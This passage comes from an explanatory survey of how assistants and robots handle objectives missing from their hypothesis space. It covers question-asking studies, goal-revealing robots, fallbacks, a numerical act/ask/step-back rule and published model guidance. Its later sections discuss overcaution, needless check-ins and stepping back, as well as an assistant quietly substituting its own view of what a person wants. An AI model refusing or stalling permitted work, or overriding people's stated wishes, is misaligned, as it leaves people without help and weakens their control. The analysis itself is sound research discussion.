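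In a second 12-person study, editing the belief and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned objective (p < 0.001 for both), and doing both worked better than doing either alone. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct diagnosis beforehand, so this study, like the first, didn't test detection. Participants rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8 out of 100, while the people who had given demonstrations in the earlier experiment rated theirs at 31.7. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

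Naming one feature can also do harm. In simulations with a single neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers kept raising that feature's weight, and since the total length of the weights was limited, the others shrank. The robot couldn't learn from the answers how to balance the features. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

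### Training a language model to ask

Someone using a language assistant can describe a missing preference in words, but the assistant still has to decide what to ask about. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much the answer should improve the final result:

value = expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result now

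Under this definition, a question has no value if no answer would change what the assistant does, however uncertain the assistant is. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table matters more than the food.

The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions about image requests. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and had another model turn the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant questioned a simulated user, a language model that knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it included. It made 32 attempts at each request, and the training reinforced those that scored above their average.

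The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details with one question per detail, and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without any questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop. When it could ask up to two questions per hidden detail, it usually asked fewer than one, and it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The model never made this decision during training, because it kept asking until it ran out of questions or the user stopped answering. The researchers also trained a version on simulated users who could lose patience at any point. With impatient users, that version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained on patient users.

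In a study with 76 people and 456 rounds, participants looked at a photograph, asked for an image of it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain is the difference in similarity between an image made from the participant's first request and one made after the questions, where the maximum similarity is 1. Both gains were small, but the trained model's was nearly twice as large, and it asked fewer questions. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and the answers were about 17 words longer.

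This is closer to asking about an absent objective than the robot studies are, because the assistant has no list of what might be missing. But every training request was missing something, so the model couldn't learn what a complete one looks like. The hidden details were also all things people mention when describing a photograph, so the training wouldn't necessarily teach a model to ask what the picture is for. Participants could look up any answer in the photograph, which someone with only a vague idea can't do.

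### Arranging situations that reveal a goal

People also give answers through their actions, and a robot can influence which actions they take next. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have the robot steer towards *critical decision points*, where different goals call for different next actions. They score each situation by

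M = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of known goals, πᵢ gives the probability of each next action for someone with goal i, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a kitchen robot can't tell whether someone is making salad or stew, it gathers the remaining ingredients, which both dishes need. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this method added 0.70 unnecessary steps, compared with 7.02 for a method that maximised information and 11.0 for one that updated its belief without trying to influence the person. The tests on a physical kitchen robot were two case studies with a researcher as the cook. In a game of hide-and-seek, also against a researcher, the robot caught the hider in 27 time steps, while two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer.

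The robot receives a finite list of goals and typical ways of pursuing each. It assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their goal. If the person's goal is missing from the list, the score M can lead the robot to watch the wrong place. Suppose the list includes A and B but not C, and a corridor has two junctions. At the first, the routes to A and B both continue straight ahead, and C is to the left. At the second, A is to the left and B is to the right. M is zero at the first junction, so the robot has no reason to watch the person there, although someone heading for C would turn off at that point.

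Part of the method could still help, because the robot prefers actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching water, and these are less likely to be wrong for a dish that isn't among its recipes.

### Burden, leading questions and a fixed vocabulary

Many requests for help will be unnecessary if missing objectives are rare. Suppose an objective is missing in 1% of tasks, and a detector catches all of these cases but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other tasks. About five in six alarms are then false, and a robot that responds to each by requesting ten feature traces will soon annoy its owner. Asking a quick yes-or-no question first would prevent most of these requests. Merker and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot ask whether a neglected feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

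Open questions take more effort, and people can't always answer them fully. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) cite 2008 research in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important. Molinaro and colleagues propose that AI systems suggest goals inferred from a person's work, which the person can then revise, but they warn that confirming every change could become a burden.

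A suggestion can remind people of something they forgot, but it can also lead them. If the robot asks someone whether they are worried about the laptop, they may say yes because it sounds like a sensible worry. In Merker and colleagues' first study, people who heard the name of one feature became less consistent about the others. An assistant can reduce this influence by asking an open question before making suggestions.

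Software may also force a good answer into the categories it already has. In Ghose and colleagues' physical kitchen, the cook described each action aloud, and a program matched the words to the nearest action on a fixed list. If a cook said they were marinating tomatoes, the program might record mixing. The assistant would do better to keep the original words and treat a poor match as a possible sign that a category is missing.

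### Checking that the enlarged space fits

The person may teach the wrong feature, or the robot may learn it badly, so the assistant should check whether its enlarged hypothesis space explains the person's behaviour. In feature expansive reward learning, the robot sets the new weight and replans, but doesn't estimate β again until the next push.

Checking the new feature against the original push would take little extra work, and the push can still serve as a test because the network learned only from the traces. If the push had a squared effort of 10, and a push of squared effort 1 would have changed the distance to the table equally, the earlier formula for a single push gives a β̂ of 0.39. If the smallest push with the same effect on the new feature has a squared effort of 9, β̂ for that feature is 3.5, and the new feature explains the push. If β̂ stays low, the person may have taught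 something other than what they were pushing for, or a second feature may be missing.

Later behaviour is a stronger test, because if there are enough features, one of them will fit almost any single push. Suppose the walker says, after ten steps, that they are going to C. The assistant adds the hypothesis that they are going to C, under which each step towards C has a probability of 0.85, and scores it only on the steps that follow. Three more steps towards C are 39 times as probable under this hypothesis as under random stepping. Each step in another direction would divide that ratio by five and suggest that the assistant had misunderstood the answer.

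Even a good fit doesn't show that the list is complete. The walker may want to reach C and also avoid stairs, and the assistant can't observe that second preference until a route with stairs is available.

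## Falling back to cautious behaviour, and choosing between the responses

An assistant can't always hand over control or ask a question, because the person may be asleep or busy, or there may not be enough time. In those cases it needs a *fallback*, a way of behaving that does tolerably well without knowing the objective. Bobu and colleagues argue that how a robot should respond to low confidence depends on the setting. A robot moving an object together with a person can stop and ask, while one doing its own task close to someone may do better to ignore a push it can't explain and carry on.

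Every fallback protects something, and each can also do harm.

| Fallback | What it protects | A case in which it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the unexplained input and carry on | What the robot has already learned, against clumsy or accidental pushes | Someone pushes the arm because hot coffee is about to spill on a child. |
| Return to the earlier belief | The same, but by degrees | A care robot has learned that residents like the lights on, and one resident pushes its hand from the switch because she has a migraine. |
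| Weight objectives by confidence | The parts of the task that the robot understands | The robot carefully avoids the laptop and carries the cup over someone's lap. |
| Plan for the worst case | People's physical safety | A robot carrying an inhaler waits for a busy corridor to empty. |
| Limit side effects | Things that nobody told the assistant to care about | A robot leaves the power on at a smoking socket because cutting it would also switch off the freezer. |
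| Stop | Whatever the next action could damage | A car stops in the fast lane of a motorway. |

### Averaging over β and weighting by it

Bobu and colleagues give two formulas for planning with the joint belief b(θ, β). The first picks the trajectory x with the lowest average cost:

minimise Σ b(θ, β) C(x; θ)

The second also multiplies each cost by β:

minimise Σ b(θ, β) β C(x; θ)

Both sums run over all pairs of θ and β. In the first formula, β affects the plan only through the belief over θ. If only β = 0 explains a push, that belief doesn't change, so the robot also keeps any mistakes that were in it before the push.

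The second formula favours the objectives in which the robot has the most confidence. Suppose the robot gives "stay close to the table" a probability of 0.6 with an average β of 0.5, and "stay away from the laptop" a probability of 0.4 with an average β of 10.

| Path | Cost if the table matters | Cost if the laptop matters | Average cost | Confidence-weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, across the laptop | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 16.3 |
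| High, around the laptop | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The robot takes the low path under the first formula and the high one under the second.

Confidence-weighting by itself doesn't make a robot cautious when an objective is missing, though. If both values of β were a thousand times smaller, both weighted costs would shrink by the same factor and the robot would still take the high path. A low β makes the robot do less only if the formula has a term that β doesn't multiply, such as a penalty for side effects. Suppose moving a cup lowers the robot's cost by 4 but incurs a side-effect penalty of 2. The robot would move the cup at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the improvement counts for only 0.4, so it would leave the cup alone. The designer would have to calibrate the penalty, just as they would a threshold for β.

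### Limiting side effects without knowing the objective

A penalty for side effects needs a definition of a side effect that doesn't rely on the missing objective. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) propose one in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary objectives and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them later:

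penalty for action a = average over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

Here Qᵢ is the value the agent could still achieve under auxiliary objective i. Smashing a vase gets a high penalty because many objectives involve an intact vase or a clear floor. In small grid worlds, the agents behaved conservatively and still did their tasks, even with randomly generated auxiliary objectives. This is encouraging for an assistant with a gap in its hypothesis space, because the auxiliary objectives needn't include the true one.

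But the penalty covers only changes that affect what the agent can do afterwards. A robot that swings a cup past someone's face without spilling anything makes no such change, so the penalty wouldn't replace the missing feature for distance to people. It also wouldn't apply to a robot that reads someone's diary and puts it back.

### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planning works well for keeping out of someone's way, because physics limits how people can move. A person who moves at no more than 2 metres per second will be within 4 metres of their present position two seconds from now, whatever their goal, so the robot can avoid that circle without a list of goals. But the circle covers 50 square metres, which is why such robots get stuck in corridors. Planning for the worst case only when confidence falls, as the driving monitor by Tian and colleagues does, is a sensible compromise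 if the confidence estimate reacts in time.

Nothing comparable limits what people can want. Anything an assistant might do, including nothing, would be terrible under some objective a person could have. If the assistant considers every conceivable objective, all its options therefore have equally bad worst cases. If it considers only those in Θ, it leaves out the person's true objective. Worst-case planning can keep a robot from hitting the walker on the way to C, but a porter can't use it to decide where to take the luggage.

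### When stopping isn't safe

Stopping is only as safe as the situation it leaves people in, even if it seems the most cautious response. A robot shouldn't stop halfway through lifting a patient out of bed. A software agent that halts while moving a customer database may leave half the records in the old system and half in the new one. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing stopping points beforehand and having the assistant continue to the nearest one.

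The assistant also needs to understand its situation well enough to pick the right way of stopping. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. A review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a scrape with another car, but here it made her injuries worse.

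### A rule for choosing

An assistant that suspects the person's objective is missing from its hypothesis space, Θ, can act on its best candidate, ask, or step back. Let q be the probability that the objective is missing. For simplicity, suppose the best candidate is right whenever the objective is in Θ. Correct help is worth 10 to the person, wrong help −20 and stepping back 0. Asking a question subtracts 1 from this value and reveals whether the objective is in Θ. The assistant then helps if it is and steps back if it isn't.

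Acting is worth 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q on average, and asking is worth 9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q.

| q | Acting | Asking | Stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −17.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −18.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The assistant should act when q is below 0.05, ask when it is between 0.05 and 0.90, and step back when it is above 0.90. The lower limit is the loss from asking a question divided by the harm of wrong help (1/20). The upper limit is 1 minus the loss from asking a question divided by the value of correct help (1 − 1/10).

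The limits move a great deal with the costs.

| Situation | Act if q is below | Ask if q is between | Step back if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The person is busy, so a question costs 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The person is asleep, so a question costs 7 | 0.33 | never | 0.33 |
| Wrong help costs 200 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stepping back costs 15 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.96 | 0.96 |
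| Stepping back costs 15, and the delay makes a question cost 10 | 0.83 | never | 0.83 |

The situation in the last row is like that of a car in fast traffic. Stopping is nearly as bad as going the wrong way, and there is no time to ask, so the car should keep following its best guess even when that guess is probably wrong.

That conclusion depends on having only three options. Suppose the sleeping person's assistant can also do a small, reversible part of the task, such as putting clean plates on the counter instead of in a cupboard. Doing this part is worth 4 if the objective is in Θ and −1 if it is missing, or 4 − 5q on average. The assistant should do the whole task only if q is below 0.24, do the reversible part if q is between 0.24 and 0.80, and step back if q is higher. Without the reversible option, it would have done the whole task up to q = 0.33.

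The kind of question matters too. If the person can say what they want and the assistant can then do it, asking is worth 9 whatever q is. The assistant should then ask whenever q exceeds about 0.03, and never has to step back. It also matters how long the answer stays useful. If the same task comes up 20 times and one question settles them all, the harm of not asking is 20 times as large while the burden of asking is the same, so the lower limit falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. An assistant that considers only the present task will therefore ask too little when it starts work in a new home.

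### The weak point is q

The rule needs a good estimate of q, which has to come from one of the detectors described earlier. Suppose the true objective is missing in 10% of tasks, and a detector catches 60% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. After an alarm, q is 0.57, so the assistant should ask. After no alarm, q is 0.045, which is narrowly low enough for the assistant to act.

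Now suppose the detector really catches only 40%, because the missing objectives in people's homes differ from those its designers tested. When there is no alarm, q is 0.066, and the assistant should ask every time. Acting by mistake loses little, since acting is worth 8.0 and asking 8.3.

Large errors lose far more value. If the assistant believes q is 0.01 when it is really 0.5, it acts and gets an average value of −5, when asking would have given 4. Such errors are likely when a known objective happens to fit the behaviour, as avoiding the laptop did in one of the coffee-cup tests.

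An assistant can check its detector by occasionally asking the person even when the rule tells it to act. If 100 of these questions reveal no missing objective, the true rate of missing objectives in those cases is probably below 3%, which would justify acting. At one question every 20 tasks, this takes 2,000 tasks. A fleet of robots could gather that many answers in a day, but the result would be an average over homes, and an owner with unusual preferences might be much worse off.

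### Outcomes that nobody listed

The value of −20 for wrong help is also a guess at the average harm of frustrating a wish that the designers didn't think of. Suppose one such case in 50 does 2,000 units of harm instead of 20, because the assistant deletes the only copy of someone's photographs. The average harm then rises to about 60, and the limit for acting falls from 0.05 to 0.017, but the calculation looks just as precise if the designers leave this outcome out.

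One response is to choose by worst cases instead of averages. The *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −20 for acting, −1 for asking and 0 for stepping back, so the assistant always steps back, even if q is one in a million. *Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from what would have been best. Acting can fall short by 20, stepping back by 10 and asking by only 1, so the assistant always asks. Neither rule uses q, so a bad detector can't distort the choice, but a good one can't improve it. Both rules can also go wrong if the list of outcomes is incomplete, because the true worst case may be missing from it.

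Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) is more moderate. It allows a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest average value over that range. If the assistant knows only that q lies between 0.02 and 0.30, the lowest average value is 1 for acting and 6 for asking, so it asks. If the range is 0.001 to 0.01, it acts. This rule seems the best suited of these to an assistant with an imperfect detector, because the designer can widen the range where there has been little testing.

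Economists and philosophers call it *unawareness* when someone hasn't thought of a relevant possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives a theory of how that person's beliefs should change when they discover a new one. The new possibility takes probability from the old ones but leaves the ratios between their probabilities the same.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) dispute the claim that learning of a new possibility leaves the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. In their example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Then somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for you. The suggestion makes an affair less probable relative to their merely being good friends. Similarly, when an assistant learns of a new objective,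 it may also have to reconsider how well the person's earlier behaviour supports the old ones.

Neither argument covers what the assistant should do *before* it knows what is missing. Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) addresses this with a theory of people who suspect that there are consequences they can't yet describe. Such a person's choices reveal a probability of meeting an unknown consequence and a utility for it, which reflects how much they fear or welcome the unknown. A designer could use this idea to choose a value for the harm of wrong help. Suppose asking a question counts as a harm of 1, and the designer is happy for the robot to act at q = 0.02 but wants it to ask at 0.03. These choices imply that the designer puts the harm of wrong help between 33 and 50. This method makes the designer's attitude explicit and consistent, but not necessarily correct.

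In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson point out that people seem to learn to recognise when they are likely to have overlooked something. This suggests estimating q from experience with similar settings as well as from current behaviour. A robot in its first week with a new family should start from a higher q than one that has gone a year without a surprise. It should also raise q when a guest arrives, even if nobody has done anything odd yet.

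### Published guidance for language assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how GPT and Claude models respectively should behave, also give guidance on this choice. Both rely mainly on judgement instead of numerical limits.

OpenAI released a new version of the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now have to handle situations their instructions don't address while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover several readings at once. If people might not endorse their own request on reflection, it should check with them, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. For example, it can help someone reconsider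 before sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as the decision itself. OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. An assistant that suspects a missing objective may therefore raise the possibility, but shouldn't quietly substitute its own.

OpenAI also relies on limiting side effects. According to its March 2026 *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents with incomplete instructions should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling what they change in the real world. Users have been able to override this control explicitly since October, a change that Mowshowitz regrets. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions "as appropriate". This fits the choice rule, in which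 a question has value only if the answer could change what the assistant does.

Anthropic's guidance gives more weight to the downsides of holding back. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says that Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request and ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It counts checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault, and says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". In the choice rule, stepping back therefore carries a penalty. If that penalty is 5, the limit for acting rises from 0.05 to 0.067 and the limit for stepping back from 0.90 to 0.93.

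They are much stricter about severe or irreversible harm, which Claude should avoid causing even when asked to. They also call for Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop, because doing nothing is rarely harmful. This assumption is fair for a chatbot but weaker for an agent halfway through moving a database.

These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

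A missing objective is one of the hard cases because the situation may not seem ambiguous to the assistant. An assistant that asks only when it can't decide between interpretations would soon stop asking on the walk to C.

Some preferences are also hard to learn by asking. Askell and Carlsmith describe *background desiderata*, standards that people hold but might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. A programmer who wants a bug fixed probably also wants the program to stay in the same programming language, but would hardly think to say so. The safest course is therefore for the assistant to change only what the repair requires. For the same reason, Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them.
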